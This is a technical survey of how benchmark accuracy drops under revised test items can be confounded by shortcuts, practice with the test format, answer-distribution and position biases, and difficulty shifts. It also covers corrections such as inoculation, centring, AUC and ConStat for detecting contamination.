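### New items that no model had seen

The researchers then built 368 new items, using Wikipedia sentences written after 1 September 2026 as premises. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not among the tested models, wrote the hypotheses for most of them. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the items on which the labels agreed.

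Of these items, 168 followed MNLI's style and 148 avoided its best-known cues. The other 52 paired sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles. In the MNLI-style set, 39% of contradictions contained a negation word, compared with none in the set that avoided the cues.

| What remained of the text | Retention on MNLI-style items | Retention on cue-free items |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50% to 75% | 37% to 57% |
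| Only nouns and verbs | 42% to 59% | 62% to 74% |

When nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free items. When only nouns and verbs were left, the reverse was true for all seven models tested this way. Memorisation of the items cannot explain either result.

The sets are small, so for a single model the difference in retention between the two styles has a margin of error of roughly 16 points, larger than five of the eight gaps in the test without nouns. The models also answered the same items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. Most items had only one human label, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. The reversal is still hard to explain without cues, because a general difference in difficulty should favour the same set both times.

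Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness on such familiar benchmarks reflects shortcuts in the data more than memorisation. A model can learn those shortcuts during fine-tuning. RoBERTa, which was trained on MNLI's training set but not its test items, had the highest retention of any model on MNLI.

Background knowledge can have a similar effect. The researchers also tested models on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that come with evidence passages. On the yes/no questions, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages, probably because they already knew the biology. A small drop when the passages are removed shows that a model can answer without them, so it isn't evidence that the model can read a passage.

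### Practice with the test format

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that practice with a type of test distorts comparisons between models. For example, a model might train on many multiple-choice questions without seeing any from the benchmark. The researchers consider this acceptable, unlike training on the test questions.

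Among 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, those dating from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with similar amounts of computing power.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each benchmark.

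To check this remedy, the researchers gave the practice data to copies of the older models. The copies scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the unpractised models. When both groups received the same further training, the gap fell to 0.6 points.

Another experiment suggests that the newer models had not simply memorised more questions. The usual evaluation for two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same, so the advantage probably came from skill with the multiple-choice format.

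These experiments measured scores on original benchmarks, but the same remedy applies to accuracy drops. Researchers can give the base and fine-tuned models the same practice on questions that are in neither the original nor the revised set, then measure each model's drop.

Practice with the test format can make a drop smaller when a revision changes the layout, because an unpractised base model may then miss questions it would otherwise get right. But if the base model already fails at the format on the original questions, it has few correct answers to lose, so practice could make its drop larger. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), for example, Qwen3-4B scored only 13% on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, largely because it did not follow the answer template.

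Giving two models equal practice on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches them mathematics as well as the test format. If the gap between them then closes, the weaker model may have learned the mathematics during practice.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* uses a method that gives the model less new information. The method first trains the model with reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. It then trains the model on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding each response that matches the model's most common answer to that question over repeated attempts.

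This method raised the MATH-500 score of a base Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 0.6% to 40.5%. A version already fine-tuned by reinforcement learning had a published score of 50.0% and scored 46.3% after the same practice. The gap between the two shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. The base model evidently had far more mathematical ability than its first score showed.

When the researchers instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 worked examples, its MATH-500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

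Letting a model practise on the benchmark's own questions would be a problem in a test for memorisation. The researchers also had the model practise on 250 MATH-500 questions and tested it on the other 250, and accuracy was nearly the same on both halves. Researchers comparing accuracy drops could therefore reserve some questions for practice.

### Practice with the kind of revision

Training a model on text revised in the same way as the test can also make the drop smaller. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments, RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MNLI and 72.8% when the nouns were removed, a drop of 15 points. When they trained it on text without nouns, it scored 85.8% on the original test and 77.7% on the version without nouns, a drop of 8 points. The second model could not recover the missing nouns, but its training had made it more accurate without them.

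In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) compared six programming models after fine-tuning on about 30,000 instructions and solutions, either unchanged or with alterations such as typing errors, synonyms and changes of tense. The table shows the average share of HumanEval problems the models solved.

| Training | Original problems | Altered problems | Relative drop (average over models) |
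|---|---|---|---|
| None (base models) | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Unchanged instructions | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Altered instructions | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary task training without altered instructions. Fine-tuning can therefore greatly reduce the accuracy drop by teaching the model to follow instructions in general. The altered instructions reduced the drop further but raised accuracy on altered problems by only half a point.

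### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Briefly training a model on revised examples can show whether its accuracy dropped because the revisions were unfamiliar. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed this test in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* for benchmarks designed to expose weaknesses in models. They train a model on the original dataset and measure its accuracy on the original and revised versions. They then train it on a few revised examples and test it again on separate questions from both versions.

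They describe three main outcomes:

- **The gap closes and original accuracy stays high.** The model could handle the revised questions but had seen too little like them in training.
- **Accuracy hardly changes on either set.** The revision exposes a weakness that brief practice does not fix.
- **Original accuracy falls.** Something in the revised examples conflicts with the original data, such as a different balance of answers or a new shortcut.

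One revision of the MNLI benchmark added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, and another added "and true is true". For a model called ESIM, fine-tuning on 100 revised examples closed over 90% of the accuracy gap between the original and revised benchmarks in both cases. Fine-tuning did little to close the gap caused by spelling errors.

Fine-tuning ESIM on 100 examples from a set meant to test numerical reasoning closed the entire gap between its accuracy on the original questions and on that set. However, its accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. ESIM had probably not learned arithmetic from so few examples, since three simple rules could answer over 80% of the revised questions. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and the right label for 95% of these was "neutral".

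Inoculation would add useful information to a comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Suppose researchers give both models in the running example the same 100 revised questions for practice, and then test them on others:

| | Original set | Revised set | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model before practice | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Base model after practice | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
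| Fine-tuned model before practice | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Fine-tuned model after practice | 90% | 77% | 13 points |

Unfamiliarity caused most of the base model's larger drop, but it does not explain the fine-tuned model's remaining 13-point drop. Memorisation could explain it, because practice on other questions would not help the model answer the revised questions if it had only recalled the original answers. A lack of skill could also explain it, if the revised questions are harder.

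Practice with the test format can itself teach a shortcut. In Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test, each altered passage ends with a misleading sentence, so a model can improve by ignoring the last sentence. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, checked for this by shuffling the sentences. After practice on 700 examples, their model's accuracy rose by 11 points on the unshuffled version but only 5.4 on the shuffled one. They describe no separate test split, so part of both gains may come from questions the model had practised.

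### Whether the gain extends to new kinds of revision

*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) found much larger gains from practice. Models judged worked solutions to equations such as 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5. The usual solution begins by subtracting 2*x* from both sides. An altered solution might first double both sides, which is unusual but valid. Some solutions of each kind contained a mistake.

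The models had to find the first wrong step or report that there was none. The researchers fine-tuned them on solutions with explanations that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had improved.

| Model | Usual solutions | Altered solutions | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, base | 98.1% | 24.1% | 74.0 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B, fine-tuned | 85.7% | 59.0% | 26.8 points |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 86.0% | 14.4% | 71.7 points |
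| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 52.5% | 36.6% | 15.9 points |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, base | 95.9% | 19.8% | 76.1 points |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, fine-tuned | 97.9% | 93.7% | 4.2 points |

Phi-4-Reasoning improved greatly on altered solutions and lost no accuracy on the usual ones. Qwen3-14B's accuracy drop between the two sets also shrank, but largely because it became worse at checking usual solutions. When it only had to say whether every step was valid, the fine-tuned version did worse than the base model on both sets, although its drop was 14 points, compared with 34 for the base model.

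Another version of Phi-4-Reasoning had no drop in accuracy. It was fine-tuned without Gemini's explanations, and its verdicts were decided by majority vote over seven answers. It accepted every solution as valid, and because a third of the solutions in each set were valid, it scored 33.3% on both.

These results do not show whether the successful models learned to check algebra in general. The training data covered all six kinds of alteration in the test, although the equations were different. Mazdarani and Toxtli leave tests on unseen kinds of alteration to future work.

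Other experiments give reason for doubt. *MatheMagic* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all but one of its changes to the rules of arithmetic and tested the model on the one left out. In the reported examples, accuracy ranged from 25.5 points lower than before fine-tuning to 0.4 points higher.

In the programming study, training StarCoderBase-1B on instructions with typing errors reduced its relative drop on such errors to 13%, compared with 33% when it was trained on unchanged instructions. But it also solved fewer of the problems with altered words, 15.2% compared with 18.4%.

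Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, trained RoBERTa on 500 altered statements about tables and found that training on one kind of alteration could raise or lower accuracy on another. Training on negated statements raised accuracy on negated statements from 46.9% to 71.9%, but lowered it on misspelled ones from 57.3% to 52.8%. Training on statements with changed numbers raised accuracy on those with changed locations from 70.2% to 83.0%.

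Transfer seems more likely in the algebra study than in *MatheMagic*, because the same principle applies to all six alterations. Each step must preserve the solutions, or the solver must check for extra ones. Training on five kinds of alteration and testing on the sixth, leaving out each kind in turn, would show whether the models learned that principle.

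## When the revision changes the distribution of answers

The version of Phi-4-Reasoning that accepted every algebra solution had an accuracy equal to the share of solutions that were valid. That share was one third in both the original and altered sets, so its accuracy did not drop. If two thirds of the altered solutions had been valid, its accuracy on them would have doubled, even though it still could not tell valid solutions from invalid ones.

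A revision can change how often each answer is correct, as in that example. It can also change how often the model gives each answer while the correct answers stay the same, for instance if the model defaults to "yes" when the revision has made a question unintelligible. Either change can raise or lower accuracy without any difference in what the model has learned or memorised.

### One level of knowledge, three scores

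Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of true-or-false questions and guesses the rest. If the original set has equal numbers of true and false statements, half its guesses are right whether it tends to guess "true" or "false", so it scores 40% + 30% = 70%. A revision then makes "false" the right answer to every question, and the model still knows 40% of the answers.

| How the model guesses | Original set | Revised set | Accuracy drop |
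|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 70% | 100% | −30 points |
| "True" and "false" equally often | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Always "true" | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

More generally, let *k* be the share of answers the model knows and *g* the share of its guesses that are "false". Then:

- original accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2
- revised accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*
- accuracy drop = (1 − *k*) × (½ − *g*)

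Accuracy on the balanced original benchmark does not depend on *g*, so it does not reveal how a model guesses. Fine-tuning can change how the model guesses without adding any knowledge, for example if "false" is the right answer to most training questions. If the base model guesses "false" 40% of the time and the fine-tuned model 60%, the base model loses 6 points on the revised benchmark and the fine-tuned model gains 6. Their drops differ by 12 points, even though the fine-tuned model has neither learned nor memorised anything about the subject.

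The drop also depends on how many questions the model can answer correctly without guessing. A model that guesses "true" on the rest loses 30 points if it can answer 40% of the questions and 10 points if it can answer 80%.

### Numerical claims that become false

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) report results separately for each direction in which the answer can change. Their models read a claim and a passage of evidence, then decide whether the claim is true. For example, the claim that US unemployment fell to 3.5% in February 2020 becomes false when the researchers change the figure to "six percent".

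The revisions alter the numbers in six ways: writing them in words, adding "about", giving a range, substituting a random value, making the value negative, and masking the digits with "#" symbols. The first three each have a harmless version that keeps a true claim true and a misleading version that makes it false. The other three always make a true claim false, and all six leave a false claim false.

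About 30% of the original test claims are true, but only 10% of the altered ones are. A program that always answered "false" would therefore score about 70% on the original claims and 90% on the altered ones.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different mixtures of claims. The table shows accuracy by direction, averaged over the alterations.

| Training | Unaltered true claims | True claims that stay true | True claims that become false | False claims that stay false |
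|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 86.4% | 84.9% | 62.8% | 94.8% |
| Original claims only | 95.8% | 95.8% | 8.7% | 97.1% |
| Original claims and all six alterations | 93.2% | 91.4% | 97.7% | 98.1% |
| Altered claims only | 94.7% | 94.5% | 98.7% | 96.8% |

The model trained only on original claims labelled 95.8% of the true ones as true. If changing the numbers never affected its answers, it would be right on 4.2% of the misleading versions. It scored 8.7%, which is close to that, so it was barely using the numbers.

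Aarnes and Setty conclude that the model had learned to confirm a claim's wording instead of checking the claim against the evidence. A general tendency to answer "true" can't explain the 87-point drop, because the model rejected 97% of the false claims. Memorisation of the tested claims during fine-tuning can't explain it either, because the researchers kept those claims out of the training data. Fine-tuning can therefore cause a drop this large without the model having memorised the test questions.

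Counting how often the model repeats the old answer would not help here, because when only two answers are possible, every mistake on a claim that has changed from true to false is also the old answer.

Pooling the directions would hide most of the problem, because most of the altered claims were originally false and the model trained on originals did well on those. Its average score, weighted by the number of altered claims in each group, would be roughly 80%, compared with 96.5% on the unaltered claims.

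The scores near 98% also need checking, because a model could reach them by calling every altered claim false. The harmless alterations provide a check. The next table compares 190 ranges that include the original figure, such as "25–35 million" in place of 30 million, with 190 that exclude it, such as "10–15 million".

| Training | Harmless range (true) | Misleading range (false) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
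| None (base model) | 85% | 82% | 84% |
| Original claims only | 95% | 9% | 52% |
| Originals and random values | 18% | 94% | 56% |
| Originals and numbers in words | 34% | 96% | 65% |
| Originals and all six alterations | 93% | 96% | 94% |
| Altered claims only | 96% | 98% | 97% |

The model trained on random values scores about as well on misleading ranges as the one trained on all six alterations, but it also rejected 82% of the harmless ranges. It had mostly learned to reject unfamiliar numbers, and its average score is little better than guessing. The models trained on all six alterations could tell the two kinds of range apart, so a change in how often they give each answer does not explain their scores.

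Aarnes and Setty offer further evidence that the training taught models to compare quantities. Training on all six alterations raised the base model's score by 7.5 points when the new number was within 10% of the old one, but by only 2.9 when it differed by more than 100%. They argue that a model that relied on signs of editing would gain most on conspicuous changes. However, the base model already scored 96.7% on the largest changes, which left little room for improvement. Training removed 88% of the mistakes on the largest changes and 62% on the smallest, so this evidence depends on measuring the gains in points.

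The skill was also narrower than the scores suggest. On VitaminC, a dataset in which the evidence changes and the claim stays the same, the model trained on all six alterations scored 78%, against 91% for the base model. The trained model accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim of more than $25 million, apparently because the figures were close. Its most common mistake on VitaminC was to judge a false claim true, whereas a bias towards answering "false" would have produced the opposite mistake.

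### Revised sets with one right answer

In some revised sets, every example has the same correct answer. *Teaching a Language Model to Distinguish Between Similar Details* (Achard, 2024) altered 100 contradictions from SNLI, a natural language inference benchmark with the same three labels as MNLI, and all 100 remained contradictions. In one, the first sentence describes a worker on top of a restaurant and the second describes a worker in a restaurant, but the model, ELECTRA-small, answered that the first implied the second.

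The model scored 89.2% on SNLI's test set and 62% on the altered contradictions. Achard then fine-tuned it on three different sets of examples.

| Further training | SNLI test set | Highly similar SNLI contradictions | Altered contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 91.2% | 62% |
| 300 ordinary SNLI examples | 89.1% | 90.6% | 62% |
| 100 altered contradictions | 88.4% | 93.7% | 72% |
| 100 altered contradictions and 200 ordinary examples with the other labels | 88.9% | 92.9% | 75% |

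A model that always answered "contradiction" would score 100% on the altered set. Training on contradictions alone raised accuracy on both sets of contradictions and lowered it on SNLI as a whole. A stronger bias towards answering "contradiction" would produce this pattern, but so would a real improvement at spotting contradictions combined with some forgetting.

Achard added the 200 examples with other labels to keep the model from favouring "contradiction", and the model then did slightly better on the altered set. This makes a general bias toward that answer less likely. But every altered training example was still a contradiction, so the model could have learned to give that answer whenever a sentence looked altered. Altered examples with the other two labels would test for this.

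The original score also needs to come from the same examples that were revised. The 89.2% on SNLI covers all three labels, so the drop should be measured from the model's accuracy on the 100 contradictions before they were altered.

"None of the others" questions have the same design, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues expected some models to score below chance on them. When Song and Park replaced the right option with "No Answer", the average accuracy of three small models on MMLU fell from 60.2% to 17.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On three other benchmarks it fell by 37 to 51 points but stayed above 30%.

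Models may keep avoiding "None of the above" even after seeing that it can be right. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) gave models worked examples with that answer, but only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored above 48.5% on questions where it was correct.

Fine-tuning on exam questions where "none of the above" is often right could raise these scores without improving a model's knowledge of the subject. To check, researchers could replace a wrong answer with this option on half the questions. A model that always chose it would then score 50% instead of 100%, and a model that never chose it would miss only the half where that option was correct.

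### Models that fall back on one answer

In the experiments by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, deleting words left the answer key unchanged, but several models began to give the same answer to almost every item. The table shows the share of items that received a model's most frequent answer. RTE is a benchmark in which models answer yes or no to whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second.

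| Model and benchmark | Original text | Nouns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B, RTE | 64% | 99% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, MNLI | 63% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, RTE | 59% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, RTE | 51% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MNLI | 52% | 87% |
| GPT-4o, MNLI | 38% | 65% |
| OLMo 3 7B, RTE | 62% | 60% |

A model that says "yes" to 99% of the items will score about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no benchmark. Its probabilities may still contain useful information. For example, it might give "yes" a probability of 95% when the correct answer is yes and 70% when it is no. Accuracy does not measure that difference, because the model answers "yes" in both cases.

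To recover this information, the researchers removed each model's average preference for each answer, a step called recentring. Qwen3.8-27B's drop on RTE then shrank from 35.7 to 25.3 points, and GPT-4o's drop on MNLI from 28.2 to 20.9. Recentring made the largest difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which kept 22% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI before the step and 49% after it. OLMo 3 7B had no growing preference to remove, and its drop on RTE increased slightly, from 21.7 to 23.5 points.

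Recentring requires the model's scores for each answer, and the researchers could not get these from Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7. Uncorrected answer bias may therefore explain part of the low retention of both models on MNLI.

### How centred accuracy works

Centred accuracy is accuracy after recentring. Suppose a model's score for answer *a* on item *i* is the sum of the evidence it finds in that item and a constant preference for the answer:

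*s*ᵢ(*a*) = *e*ᵢ(*a*) + *b*(*a*)

The average score for that answer over all items in the same version of the test is *ē*(*a*) + *b*(*a*), where *ē*(*a*) is the average evidence. Subtracting the average from each score leaves

*e*ᵢ(*a*) − *ē*(*a*).

The preference *b*(*a*) has cancelled out, and the answer with the highest remaining score becomes the model's answer. The calculation does not use the answer key.

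In this invented example, each number is the score for "true" minus the score for "false", so the model answers "true" when the number is positive. The revision halves the evidence and adds a preference of 1.5 for "true".

| Right answer | Original | Revised | Revised, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | +2 | +2.5 | +1 |
| False | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| True | +1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| False | −2 | +0.5 | −1 |

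The model answers "true" to all four revised items and scores 50%. Subtracting the average revised score, 1.5, from each item's score brings accuracy back to 100%.

Centring works when the evidence favours each answer about equally on average. If one answer is correct much more often, centring removes real evidence. Suppose all four revised answers are "false" and the model's scores are −4, −3, −2 and −1, so it gets every item right. Subtracting the average of −2.5 changes the last two scores to +0.5 and +1.5. The model now answers "true" to both, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Centred accuracy is therefore unsuitable for Achard's contradictions or for the numerical claims that all become false. It suits RTE better, where the answer is "yes" for 131 of 277 items.

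Centring can also mislead if the preference varies between items, for instance if a model favours "no" only when the text is short. Subtracting one average would then correct some items too much and others too little. The correction also depends on the other items in the test, so a user who asks the model one question gets the uncorrected answer. Centred accuracy therefore describes the information in a model's scores rather than the accuracy of the answers users receive.

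### The position of the right option

In multiple-choice tests, models can also favour a letter or a position. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) moved the correct answer to the same letter in every MMLU question. They tested models including an older base model, Llama2-7b, and its fine-tuned chat version.

| Position of the right option | Llama2-7b | Llama2-7b-chat |
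|---|---|---|
| Original positions | 41.8% | 46.4% |
| Always A | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| Always B | 30.4% | 69.4% |
| Always C | 36.3% | 50.1% |
| Always D | 23.4% | 28.2% |

The base model did best when the answer was A, and the chat model when it was B. If a revision kept the same questions and options but moved every answer to B, the base model would lose 11 points and the chat model would gain 23, which would look like a large improvement in robustness. If it moved every answer to A instead, the base model would gain 25 points and the chat model would lose 16.

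When a language model writes the questions for a revised benchmark, the positions of the correct answers can shift unnoticed. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that Llama models often put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. It also reports that nearly all of them used D too rarely.

The position of the correct answer still affects the accuracy of some current models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the MMLU test on newer models and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions. Without worked examples, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points, perhaps partly because the correct answers in the examples were unevenly distributed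 across positions.

Asking models to think step by step reduced the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to reason before answering could therefore shrink its drop on reordered options, even if the model learns nothing new about the subject. However, even with reasoning, GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese.

### Separating answering habits from knowledge

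The simplest precaution is to make each answer correct for the same share of questions in the revised set as in the original. If that isn't possible, researchers can report accuracy separately for each correct answer and include a confusion table, which counts how often the model gives each answer when a given answer is correct.

Suppose two models each know 40% of the answers to true-or-false questions and score 70% on a balanced original set. The revised set has 20 true statements and 80 false ones, and the models answer as follows:

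| Model and answer given | Statement is true (20) | Statement is false (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model answers "true" | 16 | 32 |
| Base model answers "false" | 4 | 48 |
| Fine-tuned model answers "true" | 10 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned model answers "false" | 10 | 72 |

On the revised set, the base model scores 64% and the fine-tuned model 82%, so the difference of drops is 18 points. But the base model is right on 80% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones, while the fine-tuned model is right on 50% and 90%. Both models average 70% across the two kinds of statement, which is also their score on the original set. The whole difference comes from the base model guessing "true" more often.

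Such an average cannot be computed when every revised answer is the same. Adding altered questions with the other answers solves this, as the harmless ranges did for numerical claims. Aarnes and Setty's altered claims still include none that change from false to true.

Researchers can ask each multiple-choice question several times, rotating the options so that each one appears once at every letter. A model that always answers A then scores exactly 25% on four-option questions. Options such as "Both A and B" need rewriting first, because their meaning changes when the other options move.

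Rotation also shows whether a model favours certain letters. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove that a common measure of letter bias is the product of two quantities:

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness of the answers to questions that flip

A question flips if the model chooses an option with different content when the order changes, and the flip rate is the share of questions that flip. If the model keeps choosing the same option, its answer lands once on every letter, so only flipped questions can make the letters uneven. A model that flips on 20% of the questions and always picks A on those can produce the same overall unevenness as one that flips on 80% and picks A 44% of the time on those.

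Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, more accurate models flipped their answers much less often. So a fine-tuned model with a higher original score will tend to lose less accuracy when a revision reorders the options, whether that score comes from skill or from memorised answers it recognises in any position.

Ok and colleagues also compared ways of correcting the bias on benchmarks with at least three options. Moving the correct option between letters changed accuracy by 16.7 points on average. Dividing out each model's estimated preference for each letter, a correction similar to centring, reduced this change to 8 to 10 points. Combining each question's results with those for the same question with its options reversed reduced it to 8.2 points.

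The second method also raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. A model can become more consistent by repeating the same mistakes, so evaluations need to report both consistency and accuracy.

Finally, researchers can use a measure that does not depend on the model's threshold for choosing between two answers, usually AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" item gets a higher score for "yes" than a randomly chosen "no" item. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of item apart has an AUC of 50%, and a constant preference for "yes" does not change the AUC.

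Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used AUC for the yes-or-no questions in BioASQ because most models increasingly answered "yes" as the evidence became harder to read. Those models stayed at 97% to 100% accuracy on questions whose answer was "yes", and almost all their losses were on questions whose answer was "no". Unlike centred accuracy, AUC works when one answer is more common than the other, but it still requires some questions with each answer and access to the model's scores.

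## When the revision changes how hard the questions are

A revision can make the questions harder or easier even if it keeps the balance of answers the same. That change in difficulty changes a model's accuracy regardless of what the model has memorised.

Suppose one model solves 80% of the original questions by skill and has memorised none. It solves only 65% of a harder revision, so its accuracy drops by 15 points. A second model also scores 80% on the original questions, but it solves 60% by skill and has memorised the answers to another 20%. If an easier revision lets it solve 80% by skill, its accuracy does not drop. Someone who looked only at the drops would suspect the first model of memorisation instead of the second.

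*MATH-Perturb*'s hard edits made the questions harder, and Park and colleagues' generated images made them easier.

### Seen and unseen sums

Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, studied this problem using addition, where the length of the numbers gives a simple measure of difficulty. They generated 1,000 sums, 100 for each total length from 5 to 14 digits. GPT-4 wrote ten ways of asking for a sum, and the researchers kept the seven that were unambiguous.

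Llama-2-7B-chat was first tested on every sum in every wording. On average it did best with "Find the sum of" and worst with "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values". The length of the numbers had a larger effect than the wording.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 700 of the sums, each in one wording, and tested it on all seven wordings of those 700 and the 300 unseen sums. At lengths of 5, 6, 7 and 11 digits, the model scored higher on unseen sums in some wordings than on seen sums in others, even though the seen sums should have had an advantage. A test that replaced a seen sum in an awkward wording with a new sum in an easy one could therefore miss the contamination.

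Some of these reversals may be due to chance. The test had only 30 unseen sums of each length, so an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

A wording's difficulty also depended on the model's training. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on only the easiest wording and another on only the hardest. Of the five wordings that neither copy was trained on, the first copy did better on four and the second on one. In another test, a copy trained on each sum four times in one wording averaged 71.0% on unfamiliar wordings, while a copy trained on each sum once in each of four wordings averaged 61.4%.

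### Subtracting the base model's drop

An obvious remedy is to subtract the base model's drop, since both models answer the same revised questions. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, treat an accuracy drop as the sum of two parts, one from earlier exposure to the questions and one from the change of form. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, this gives:

difference of drops = (base model's loss from memory − fine-tuned model's loss from memory) + (base model's loss from difficulty − fine-tuned model's loss from difficulty)

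The second bracket is zero only if the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. The drops can differ even when every question becomes harder by the same amount. In this invented benchmark, the base model can solve questions up to level 2 and the fine-tuned model up to level 4, and the revision raises every question by one level.

| Original level | Share of questions | Base model solves | Fine-tuned model solves |
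|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Both versions | Both versions |
| 2 | 20% | Original only | Both versions |
| 3 | 5% | Neither | Both versions |
| 4 | 15% | Neither | Original only |
| 5 | 10% | Neither | Neither |

The base model falls from 70% to 50% and the fine-tuned model from 90% to 75%, as in the running example, but here neither model has memorised anything. Each model loses the questions at the limit of its ability, and the base model loses more because 20% of the questions are at level 2 and only 15% are at level 4. If those shares were reversed, the fine-tuned model would have the larger drop. Using log-odds would not remove the problem, because the original questions are not equally hard.

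Subtraction can still remove a large error. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed published answers from clean and deliberately contaminated models. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible ending to a description, rewording lowered clean base models' scores by about 21 points. Rewording the wrong endings, which were designed to fool models, made the items harder for every model, so clean models would have looked contaminated without a correction.

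After the subtraction, accuracy dropped an average of 18.7 points more for eight models fine-tuned on benchmark test questions than for their base models. For two models fine-tuned only on legitimate training questions, the average difference was −1.2 points. The correction should produce a difference near zero for models like these, but this result comes from only two models, both based on Llama-2-7B.

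### How ConStat corrects for difficulty

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses many reference models instead of one base model, so the correction for difficulty can differ between weak and strong models. It defines a model as contaminated if its score on the original benchmark is higher than its score on the revised one would predict, whatever the cause.

The method has five steps:

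1. Choose reference models that are probably uncontaminated. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models from developers such as Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added a random guesser to cover low scores.
2. Run them on both sets and sort the scores on each set separately. Pair the lowest revised score with the lowest original score, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, even when the two scores come from different models.
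3. Fit a smooth curve, *H*, through the pairs. It converts a revised score into the original score expected of an uncontaminated model.
4. Calculate the excess: original score − *H*(revised score).
5. Use a bootstrap that resamples both the reference models and the questions to test whether chance could explain the excess.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the revised set. From that score, the curve predicts 37% on the original set, but the model scores 72%, so the excess is 35 points. Subtracting the revised score from the original gives a drop of only 12 points, which misses most of the inflation because the revised questions are easier.

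The separate sorting in step 2 corrects for luck. A reference model with an unusually high revised score was probably lucky and will tend to do less well on the original set, so a curve fitted to each model's own two scores would be too flat. In simulations with noisy reference models, Dekoninck and colleagues found that a version without the sorting gave false alarms.

The same calculation can reverse the conclusion in the running example, because the fine-tuned model can have a larger excess than the base model despite its smaller drop. Suppose reference models that score 50% on the revised set typically score 68% on the original, and those that score 75% typically score 82%. The base model's excess is then 70 − 68 = 2 points, and the fine-tuned model's is 90 − 82 = 8 points.

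### Three types of contamination

Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish three types of contamination by how far the inflated performance carries over.

| Type | Comparison set | What the excess suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The same questions, reworded by GPT-4 Turbo | The model depends on the published wording |
| Sample-specific | About 1,000 new questions per benchmark, written by GPT-4 Turbo in the same style | The model depends on the published questions |
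| Benchmark-specific | Another benchmark for the same task, such as MathQA for GSM8K | The model does better on this benchmark than on similar ones |

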